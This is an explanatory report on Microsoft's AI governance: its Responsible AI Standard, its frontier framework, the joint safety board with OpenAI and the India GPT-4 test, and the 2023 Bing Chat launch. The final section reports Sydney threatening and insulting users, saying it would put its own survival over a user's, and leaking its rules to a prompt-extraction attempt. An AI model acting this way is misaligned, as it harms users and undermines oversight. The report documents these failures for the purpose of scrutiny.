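# Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Its Responsible AI Governance

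## Microsoft's AI governance before the framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a policy for finding and limiting capabilities in advanced AI models that could threaten national security or endanger the public on a large scale. Microsoft published it in February 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The 2025 version covers three capabilities: significant help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; significant help in carrying out destructive cyberattacks; and the ability to do expert-level work autonomously, including AI research. The framework is a small addition to a much larger body of internal rules, which cover all the AI Microsoft builds and grew out of principles the company first drafted in 2016.

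Microsoft wrote its older AI rules mainly for systems rather than models, a distinction that matters throughout this report. A model is the trained network that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A system is what people use, and it includes the model, its interface, its filters, its standing instructions and the data it can access. The same model can be part of a search engine, a coding assistant and a hospital scheduling tool.

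### Developer, deployer and host

Microsoft develops, deploys and hosts advanced AI. Its researchers train models such as the Phi family, and it builds products on models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's partner since 2019. OpenAI has also developed frontier models on supercomputers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Azure customers can use models from OpenAI, Meta and others in their own software.

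What Microsoft can change depends on whether it is developing, deploying or hosting a model. A developer chooses the training data and can test the model at any point during development. A deployer receives a finished model and adds filters, instructions and limits on use. A host can screen what passes through its service. For example, Microsoft turned on its content filter by default for the Llama 2 models from Meta that it hosted.

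Microsoft (2023) described these arrangements in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a response to the UK government dated 26 October 2023. At the time, the company relied on OpenAI for frontier models, and it advised reading the two companies' responses together for a full account. A joint Microsoft-OpenAI board, whose procedures date from 2021, examined a frontier model before release, and Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the product.

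### From principles to rules

Microsoft adopted six AI principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Aether, a committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts that Microsoft set up in 2017, helped write them. Such principles leave most practical decisions open. For example, an engineer told to be fair still does not know which groups of people to test for, or how large a difference between them is tolerable.

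Microsoft wrote the Responsible AI Standard to turn the principles into instructions. It produced a first version in 2019 and, according to DeepLearning.AI's news item *Ethical AI 2.0*, concluded that the draft was vague. More than 30 people, including research scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers, then wrote the second version, according to Microsoft's reference guide to the Standard.

That second version, which Microsoft (2022) released publicly in June as the *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard, v2*, contains 17 goals. Nine apply to all AI systems, and five apply only to certain kinds, such as systems that imitate a human in conversation. The remaining three are one sentence each and refer teams to the company's existing privacy, security and accessibility rules.

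The goal on allocating resources and opportunities gives an idea of the detail. It covers systems whose outputs directly affect who gets what in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. The team building such a system has to:

- name the demographic groups that might fare worse, including combinations such as older women;
- check whether the data represents those groups, and collect more if it does not;
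- set a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive the resource;
- test the system against that maximum, and rework the design to shrink the differences;
- tell customers about any differences that remain and what might justify them.

The team picks the maximum. For six other goals, including those on human oversight and reliability, Microsoft likewise prescribes the steps and the product team writes its own release criteria. If a system misses its criteria for human oversight, the team consults its reviewers and plans how to manage the gap until it can close it. If a system misses its reliability criteria, the team has to reconsider the intended uses and update the documentation. A company-wide pass mark would be hard to write because the rules cover both spelling checkers and diagnostic tools. But outsiders can't tell from the published Standard how demanding any particular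 team's criteria were.

Microsoft did withdraw features in the same period. In *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*, the post that introduced the public Standard, Microsoft (2022) raised concerns about software that claims to read emotions. It cited privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, and the difficulty of generalizing inferences across regions and populations. It resolved to examine every system that purports to infer people's emotional states. *Ethical AI 2.0* reports that Azure's face recognition service stopped offering estimates of emotion, age and gender, though existing customers could keep using them until June 2023. New customers had to apply for access to the service itself.

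Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or code, brought risks that the 2022 text had not singled out. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) records that the company formalised a set of internal requirements for such systems in 2023 and kept updating them in 2024, partly to prepare for the European Union's AI Act. (Microsoft has since rebuilt the whole Standard, as Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes.)

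### Who does what

The Office of Responsible AI does most of Microsoft's central AI governance work. Its staff decide which new policies the company needs and draft them in consultation with researchers, engineers and lawyers. A separate engineering team builds the accompanying tools and writes the technical instructions. The office also advises product teams on the law, keeps the list of Restricted Uses (uses of AI that Microsoft limits or forbids internally) and runs the Sensitive Uses reviews.

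Senior executives meet every quarter in the Responsible AI Council, led by Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The council follows progress across the company and takes up the difficult decisions. The company also regularly reports to, and seeks guidance from, the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Aether's members advise and help identify and measure risks, but the executives make the decisions.

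In each division, a corporate vice president is accountable for how it follows the rules. A division lead handles the day-to-day work, helped by "champions", employees Microsoft began appointing in 2020 to spread the practices among their colleagues.

All these people work for Microsoft or sit on its board, and nothing in the structure requires anyone outside the company to approve a release. The office that writes the Standard also reviews the most consequential cases under it, which keeps the expertise in one place.

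### One product through the procedure

The Standard requires every team to complete an Impact Assessment and get its reviewers' approval before development starts. The team revisits the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release. The *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (Microsoft, 2022) illustrates the process with a fictional product, the Hospital Employee and Resource Optimization System (HEROS), which predicts how long patients will stay in hospital.

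The team starts by listing everything that people might do with HEROS, however outlandish. Hospital staff could use it to allocate beds, and administrators could use it to schedule nurses' shifts. These are the intended uses, which the team designs and tests for. Insurers could refuse to pay for stays longer than predicted, and staff could turn patients away when the system predicts a full ward. The team classes these two as unsupported uses because they are foreseeable but it has not designed or tested for them. Someone could also hack the system to manipulate the shifts, which is misuse.

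The team then identifies who could benefit from or be harmed by each intended use. In the example, it separates emergency surgery patients from scheduled ones, because emergency patients sometimes arrive without a medical history and the predictions for them may be less accurate. It also lists possible harms. A wrong prediction could cut short a patient's recovery if the system assigns beds without human approval, and a nurse could do the same by misreading a correct prediction. The team also records how mature the technology is, how complex the task is, and whether a person has to approve each decision.

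Near the end of the form comes the check for Sensitive Uses. In the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*, Microsoft (2022) gives three triggers, and a yes to any of them obliges the team to report the system to the Office of Responsible AI:

- **Consequential impact on legal position or life opportunities.** Use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or rights, or their access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare, or the terms on which they get these.
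- **Risk of physical or psychological injury.** Use or misuse could result in significant injury to an individual.
- **Threat to human rights.** Use or misuse could restrict, infringe or undermine a person's ability to realise their human rights.

The HEROS team decides that all the uses on its list are sensitive, and submits the system. In the last part of the form, the team matches each harm to a goal of the Standard. For example, low-income patients may have had short stays in the past because they could not afford longer ones, so a model trained on past records could predict short stays for them even when they are seriously ill. The team puts this harm under the allocation goal. It plans to compare the predictions for low-income patients with those for other groups, and to change the design if it finds a disparity.

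Microsoft's example does not include the outcome of the review. Under the Standard, the team would have to follow any additional requirements from the review. If a sensitive use requires higher quality than the system's normal range of operation, the team runs a separate evaluation, and if the system falls short, the Office of Responsible AI decides how to proceed. Microsoft counted more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews in the twelve months to June 2026.

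### Frontier models, compute, uplift and red teaming

People debating the most powerful models use different terms and say little about hospitals or insurers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The definition is relative, so an unchanged model can stop qualifying once other developers release better ones.

Since capability is hard to measure in advance, companies and lawmakers often use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. By this rule, a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens takes roughly 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. Microsoft chose 10^26 FLOP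 as one of the triggers in its 2025 framework, where it called the link between compute and performance "imperfect". Training methods grow more efficient, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Developers can also improve a model after pre-training (the main training run) or let it compute for longer before it answers, and neither adds to the pre-training total.

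Uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone to do harm, compared with what they could already do with existing tools. A model that repeats what is in any textbook provides almost no uplift, however alarming the subject. Uplift is high if the model can guide an amateur through the steps where amateurs usually fail. Microsoft counts freely downloadable models among the existing tools, so a new model's measured uplift can be lower because other dangerous models are already available.

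Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it, or by misusing it as a careless person might. Testers may hide instructions in a document to see whether the model follows them, or try to get it to reveal personal information. They repeat their attempts because the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Red teaming shows that a failure can happen. To measure how often, Microsoft's teams systematically test the system with large sets of prompts.

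### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced a set of voluntary promises by sixteen organisations at a summit in Seoul. Microsoft signed, and so did Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai and seven others. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the text. Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Eight numbered commitments describe what the framework should deal with:

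1. Assess risks across the life of a model, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples.
3. Describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds, among them protection for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models.
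4. Lay down what happens when a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in the ability to do all this, and check whether the safeguards are adequate.
6. Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources inside the company.
7. Report publicly on how the company carries out its promises, apart from details that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.
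8. Explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society play in assessing the models and the framework.

The signatories kept a good deal of freedom. Each sets its own thresholds and may change its approach as the science develops, if it publicly explains why. They commit to outside testing only "as appropriate", and the document contains no penalty for a company that falls short. However, the text is fairly strict about the thresholds: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Publishing only a general intention to be careful does not meet that condition.

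### Why rules about uses left a gap

Microsoft traces its framework to the Seoul commitments, which its existing rules could not have met without an addition. An Impact Assessment begins with a system's intended uses, which specify who will use it, for what purpose and where. That works for HEROS, which has two intended uses, but a general-purpose model has no such list. The 2022 guide's advice for technology that people could use in many different settings is to "list one or a few examples". This is a reasonable way to think about ordinary customers but a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, since no product team would list that as an intended use.

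Timing is also a difficulty, because the team completes its assessment before development starts, while developers often learn what a large model can do only by testing it during and after training. The safeguards from an assessment mostly apply to the product. A filter in a chatbot doesn't prevent misuse by someone who has stolen the model's weights, or through a second product that uses the same model without the filter.

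The Sensitive Uses triggers already covered systems that could help someone build a weapon, because they extend to misuse and include the risk of physical injury. The same trigger would apply to a diagnostic tool that may misread a scan and a model that could assist in a chemical attack. Both cases would go to the Office of Responsible AI, but the published Standard has no scale for what should follow. It includes no test of uplift and sets no level of weapons-related ability at which Microsoft would hold a model back.

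Microsoft also had some governance at the model level before the framework. By 2023 it had agreed with OpenAI on capability thresholds that triggered a review by their joint board. It was also preparing to have independent experts test any new, highly capable models it might train itself, on subjects including biosecurity and cybersecurity. Both arrangements were separate from the Standard, and only the first, which covered models that Microsoft shared with OpenAI, was in operation.

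Microsoft kept both approaches after the framework appeared. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed in April 2025 under a voluntary international reporting scheme, lists tracked capabilities for highly capable models, and restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses for systems. Under the framework, the older programme handles risks that depend heavily on the setting or on local law and custom. A frontier model that Microsoft builds and puts into a hospital product would have to satisfy both sets of rules.

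## The joint safety board with OpenAI and the GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed frontier models before release through a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures dated from 2021. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of the then-unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India. According to former OpenAI staff and later reporting, the board had not approved the test. Microsoft at first denied using any OpenAI model in the test, but later reportedly confirmed that it had used GPT-4.

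OpenAI's board of directors is separate from the joint safety board and governs only OpenAI. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, citing a lack of transparency in his communications. The directors' grievances included what he had told them about the safety board. Altman returned as chief executive a few days later.

### What the safety board reviewed

Microsoft described the procedure in its October 2023 response to the UK government. Microsoft and OpenAI had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one went to the safety board before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which in practice means building it into a product like Bing. Staff at both companies prepared a file on the model, using Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. They recorded how they had looked for, measured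 and worked to reduce possible harms. The file covered adversarial testing and, "as appropriate", third-party evaluations.

A review also included "model capability discovery", Microsoft's term for finding out what the model could do. In this respect the joint procedure was closer to the 2025 framework than to the Impact Assessment, which lists intended uses. Microsoft reviewed the product separately afterwards, when its staff could add filters and instructions and measure whether they worked.

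Microsoft said it had put several frontier models through the joint procedure, but it named only GPT-4. It did not say who sat on the safety board, how many seats each company had, how the members voted, where the thresholds lay or what happened if a review went badly. Its description could fit a board that can stop a release or one that only hears a presentation and gives advice. The description would have fallen short of the Seoul commitments that Microsoft signed the next year, because outsiders could not use it to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

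*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from a 2025 book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The safety board apparently approved features one at a time, and Altman thought its approval worth claiming. The safety board may have rejected the other two enhancements or not yet reviewed them.

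The partnership caused a dispute over safety before the safety board existed. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz describe it in passages of their April 2026 New Yorker investigation that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* (2026). Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of its rival Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve OpenAI's "merge-and-assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with another developer and help it if that developer came close to human-level AI first. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. Altman denied that it existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. Altman told the journalists that he doesn't remember this. On Amodei's account, Microsoft acquired a veto over part of a safety promise. By contrast, the safety board gave OpenAI, at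 least on paper, a part in reviewing what Microsoft released.

### Complaints about "Sidney"

On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's public support forum that an AI chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Microsoft's code name for the chatbot was Sydney. Gupta wrote that it had become rude after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. Mollman (2023) gives part of the transcript in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that this was useless, that nobody would listen, and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Gupta also swore at the chatbot as the exchange went on.

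Other users added to the thread. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes an exchange dated 5 December in which the chatbot claimed Parag Agrawal was still chief executive of Twitter. When the user replied that Elon Musk now owned the company, the chatbot accused them of spreading disinformation. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* reports that another user wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not recognise the product and asked whether this was a Bing issue.

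The thread attracted little notice until February 2023, when Microsoft had just launched Bing Chat and people elsewhere were getting similar replies. Ben Schmidt, who worked at the information cartography firm Nomic, found it, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus publicised it. Schmidt believed that Microsoft had also tried the chatbot in Indonesia. Neither Mollman nor Al-Sibai could confirm that the transcripts were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on Gupta's when asked by Fortune, Mollman's magazine. Still, the complaints were on Microsoft's own site more than two months before the launch, and someone inventing them could hardly have matched the later behaviour so closely.

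Microsoft confirmed that it had tested a chatbot in India. Its spokesperson Caitlin Roulston said that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing there in late 2020. This does not rule out that the Indian tests were using GPT-4 two years later, because a team can replace the model behind a feature and keep the feature's name. The transcripts do not identify the model either. Any model could make the mistake about Twitter if its training data ended before Musk bought the company in October 2022.

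Executives seem not to have known about the complaints. Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's chief executive for advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have missed a few complaints. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* took the tests as proof that the company knew of the flaws and launched anyway. Given the representative's confusion, the thread is weak evidence that the company knew. It is better evidence that complaints on the support forum did not reach the Bing team, which is a serious weakness in a public test. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, who defended such tests in February 2023 by arguing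 that "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab", but a company learns from a public test only if someone reads the feedback.

### A whistleblower and a denial

Daniel Kokotajlo linked the Indian tests to GPT-4 and the safety board in June 2024. He had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He spoke to the New York Times as an organiser of a group of current and former employees who wanted better protection for whistleblowers, and the NZ Herald also carried the story. He gave the tests in India as an example of how OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to him to slow anything down.

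He made three claims about it:

- Some OpenAI employees believed that the version of Bing in the Indian tests contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased.
- Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval before testing it.
- The safety board found out through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

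Kokotajlo offered the first claim as his colleagues' belief and the second as something he had heard. He had refused to sign OpenAI's exit paperwork, which would have barred him from criticising the company, and was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. That is good evidence of his sincerity, but what he had heard could still be wrong. His third claim accuses the safety board itself, and so OpenAI as much as Microsoft. It also fits badly with Parakhin's "zero negative feedback". If reports of strange behaviour did reach the safety board before the public launch, they apparently did not reach Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing.

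Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed the story, telling the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. If he was right, Kokotajlo's complaint about approval was also unfounded, because the joint board would have had no reason to review a test that didn't use an OpenAI model.

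The denial affected how people received the whistleblowers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. It called the India story Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and noted that Microsoft denied it.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

Hagey's account also contradicts Shaw's. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and Altman failed to tell the directors. Hagey includes this and Toner's discovery about the three enhancements in explaining how the directors lost confidence in Altman.

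Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered Farrow and Marantz's article on 6 April. The article adds that an employee took Tasha McCauley, another director, aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the journalists that it was "kind of completely ignored". In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Farrow and Marantz write that Microsoft had released "an early version of ChatGPT" without completing a required safety review. Mowshowitz takes this to mean GPT-4.

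*India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an article on the Indian news site Madhyamam, reports that after the New Yorker published its investigation, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The article is short and names no spokesperson, so its date for the confirmation calls for some caution. If the date is right, Microsoft's denial stood for 22 months. Even if Microsoft corrected itself sooner, the denial was still wrong about the main fact.

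Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the test at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that Altman kept quiet about it, unless "leadership" means only the directors. Whether Altman concealed the test or did not know about it either depends on when he found out and how much he knew.

The safety board came up again in court when Musk's lawsuit went to trial. Musk had sued Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024 for betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and the trial began in April 2026 in Oakland, California, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner and other former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility. They also called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that Campbell and that day's two other witnesses each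 suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the testimony most relevant to the safety board's rules. Ratnam (2026), in *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk*, reports that she was asked whether Altman had accurately informed her about whether OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model could skip the board's review. She answered no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel at the time, whose explanation did not match Altman's. Ratnam's report of the testimony does not link the model to India, but Murati testified under oath that senior people at OpenAI gave different answers about when the safety board had to act.

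The statements about India answer two separate questions, which model Microsoft used and whether the safety board had approved the test.

| Date | Who | Model in the Indian test | Safety board's approval | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2022 | Users on Microsoft's forum | "Sidney", with no model named | Not raised | Windows Central; Al-Sibai |
| February 2023 | Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft | "Earlier models", in tests from late 2020 | Not raised | Mollman |
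| June 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Unreleased GPT-4, as some colleagues believed | None, as he had heard | NZ Herald |
| June 2024 | Frank Shaw, Microsoft | No OpenAI model | A predecessor body approved the early 2023 release | NZ Herald |
| 2025 | Keach Hagey | GPT-4 | None | *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* |
| April 2026 | Farrow and Marantz | "An early version of ChatGPT" | Required review not complete | Mowshowitz |
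| After the New Yorker article | Microsoft | GPT-4 | No comment reported | Madhyamam |

### Why Microsoft went ahead

Microsoft has reportedly admitted using GPT-4, but in these accounts it does not admit that the test lacked approval. That allegation comes from people at OpenAI, who could all be repeating a single report that circulated within the company. It is still probably true. Microsoft's only answer to it was that the test involved no OpenAI model, which the reported admission contradicts. Microsoft also does not cite an approval for India in any of these accounts, though doing so would easily settle the dispute.

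It is much less clear whether anyone at Microsoft knowingly went around the safety board. The employee's word "breach" suggests it, as does the New Yorker's description of the review as required. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft proceeded without clearance. This would be the strongest evidence of intent, but the article may have confused the test with Bing's public launch. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relates an earlier Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting GPT-4 into Bing, and that report concerns the launch. None of these accounts identifies the person at Microsoft who decided on the Indian test, or what that person knew of the safety board's rules. The false denial doesn't settle the matter, because Microsoft may have been hiding a breach or the spokesperson's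 colleagues may have given him bad information.

The test's small size would be a poor excuse for skipping a review. Under the procedure that Microsoft described in 2023, capability triggered a review, and GPT-4 is as capable in a small test as in a large one. Microsoft mentioned no exemption for limited trials. Its Standard, released in June 2022, also required teams to revisit their Impact Assessment before each new stage of release. The Bing team may still have thought the test too small to need a review. Sydney had been running in India for about two years by then, and engineers used to updating it could have treated GPT-4 as one more update. Senior people also saw public trials as a normal way to find faults. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, said after the Bing launch that problems like Sydney's would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

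However, Microsoft wrote its description of the safety board about a year after the test, and the rules may have been looser in 2022. Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" suggests this. In 2023 Microsoft said the safety board's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through them. In 2024 its spokesperson said an earlier body had approved GPT-4. Both statements can be true if the companies kept the procedure and reorganised the board, but then nobody outside the companies knows what rules applied in November 2022. People at the two companies could have disagreed in good faith about whether a trial with the public was a "release".

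Murati's testimony gives this explanation some support, but less than it first appears to. The general counsel's answer differed from Altman's, so the rules may have been clear and Altman may have misstated them. The employee who told McCauley about a breach also evidently thought a rule applied. On balance, it is more likely that Microsoft's staff did not meet a review requirement than that the rules did not cover the test. The evidence does not show whether they ignored the requirement or overlooked it.

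The reason matters less to the safety board's value as a safeguard than the fact that the test could happen. Microsoft had the model and the servers to run it on, so its staff could connect GPT-4 to Bing without waiting for anyone at OpenAI. The two companies had promised each other to seek the safety board's approval, but this worked only if the Bing team asked for it. If Kokotajlo is right, the safety board also let the wider release go ahead after learning of the test.

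A review might not have caught the hostile replies anyway. According to Shaw, a joint body approved the early 2023 release, and Bing Chat then gave some users hostile replies similar to those Sydney had given Gupta. But the companies lost a chance to learn from the Indian test, because reviewers examining it in December 2022 could have read the forum thread two months before the launch.

Microsoft's account to the UK government also looks incomplete. It cited GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through joint review but did not mention India. The statement can be true, because a review reportedly preceded the release in early 2023. But an official reading it would have concluded that the safety board saw GPT-4 before the public did, which was probably not true in India.

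### The safety board after the restructuring

The safety board depended on the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, which has since changed. In October 2025 OpenAI recapitalised as a for-profit company, and its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of it, according to the New Yorker passage in Mowshowitz's post. Microsoft now also builds its own frontier models.

It is unclear whether the safety board survived the restructuring or the later changes to the partnership. Microsoft said in 2023 that it expected the joint process to evolve, and its spokesperson still referred to "the safety board" in June 2024, but both statements predate the restructuring. The New Yorker's reporting and Murati's testimony are more recent but concern the board's earlier years. If the board has lapsed, a new OpenAI model could still go through OpenAI's own checks and Microsoft's product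 review before it reached Bing or another Microsoft product, but the companies would no longer have a shared body to examine it.

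## The launch of Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, with a chatbot built on GPT-4, and opened it to a limited group of users. Within about a week the chatbot was insulting some users and threatening others, and on 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. A Microsoft spokesperson said that a joint body with OpenAI had approved the release. Microsoft had also run a long series of its own checks. Outsiders can compare Microsoft's later account of these checks with the chatbot messages that users published.

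### The checks before release

Microsoft described its preparations in *The new Bing* (2023), a paper last updated that April. Its staff began exploring GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022. They worked with OpenAI to red-team the model without added safeguards, to learn what it could do and how people might misuse it. Experts from several disciplines then ran numerous rounds of red teaming on Bing itself before the preview. Other testers looked for shortcomings in the new features without acting as adversaries.

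Microsoft also wanted to know how often failures would happen, since users would have millions of different conversations. It developed metrics for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), for harmful content, and for "ungrounded" content, meaning statements without support in the search results or Bing's other sources. It measured harmful content in four steps:

1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that could lead to a particular kind of harmful content.
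2. A second chatbot took a template, played the part of a user and talked to Bing.
3. GPT-4 labelled the resulting conversations, following guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from the ones its linguists use. Staff refined the guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with human ones.
4. From the labels, Microsoft calculated how well Bing avoided harmful content.

Microsoft calls this the "updated" procedure and doesn't date its parts, so some of them may be newer than the launch.

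Bing Chat had several safeguards. For each reply, the model received the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt", a set of standing instructions. Classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, checked both the user's messages and the model's replies. If a classifier flagged something harmful, Bing could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search. Users had to sign in with a Microsoft account, which discouraged abuse, and children's accounts could not join. Bing also notified users that they were interacting with an AI system.

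Microsoft considered the preview a safeguard. The company admitted people from a waitlist so that it could see how they used and misused Bing and fix the problems it found before a wider release.

### The first ten days

The chatbot's standing instructions leaked first. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) describes how Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, got the chatbot to reveal its code name, Sydney, and what appeared to be its list of rules, including one to keep the name secret. He posted a screenshot on Twitter. The leak itself did little harm, but Microsoft had set out to measure jailbreaks, among other failures, and a student had managed one shortly after the release.

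On 13 February, Twitter user Jon Uleis shared an exchange that began with a question about where the film *Avatar 2* was showing. His post, which MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years.”* (2023) reproduces, describes how the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, suggested the user's phone might have a virus, and added, "You have not been a good user."

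The most famous conversation took place the next evening. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose (2023) describes talking with Sydney for more than two hours. He introduced Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the psyche that people hide, and urged the chatbot to be as unfiltered as possible. It replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. When he pressed further, it wrote that its shadow self would want to engineer a deadly virus or steal nuclear access codes, and a filter then deleted the message.

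After about an hour, the chatbot declared that it loved Roose. He replied that he was happily married and tried to change the subject, but the chatbot kept returning to love and told him that he and his wife did not love each other. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, it gave sensible advice, with links, and then went back to declaring its love.

Five days after posting Sydney's rules, von Hagen asked the chatbot what it knew about him. It listed his public details correctly and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". In the screenshots that Futurism describes, it also threatened to call the authorities if he tried to hack it again, and wrote that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Tom's Hardware later asked the chatbot who had harmed it, and it named von Hagen and Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who had also exposed its weaknesses.

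The chatbot also repeatedly insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023). Time reports that it told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, before the messages disappeared. Roose pointed out that the chatbot could only write about such acts, not carry them out, and von Hagen did not feel in danger.

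### The cap on turns

Microsoft gave its first explanation on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft said this happened because long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and because the model sometimes mirrors the user's tone. It expected most people would never run into the problem. It also reported that 71 per cent of testers had given the AI's answers a thumbs up.

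Roose's column appeared on 16 February. On 17 February, Microsoft announced the cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day in a second *The new Bing & Edge* post. A turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the conversation. Clearing it works because the recent conversation is part of the model's input, so each strange reply would otherwise influence the next.

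Microsoft also made the chatbot quicker to end conversations. It began to answer many questions by saying that it preferred not to continue, and ITPro Today's *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About ‘Feelings’* found that mentioning feelings was enough to end a chat.

The five-turn limit lasted only days. Users complained on social media, and Microsoft raised the cap to 6 turns per session and 60 per day in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. On 24 February Microsoft raised the daily cap to 100 turns, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). In early March it raised the session cap to 8 turns and changed how it labelled the model's input. The new tags help the model distinguish between the user's words, the search results and its own earlier replies,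 according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*.

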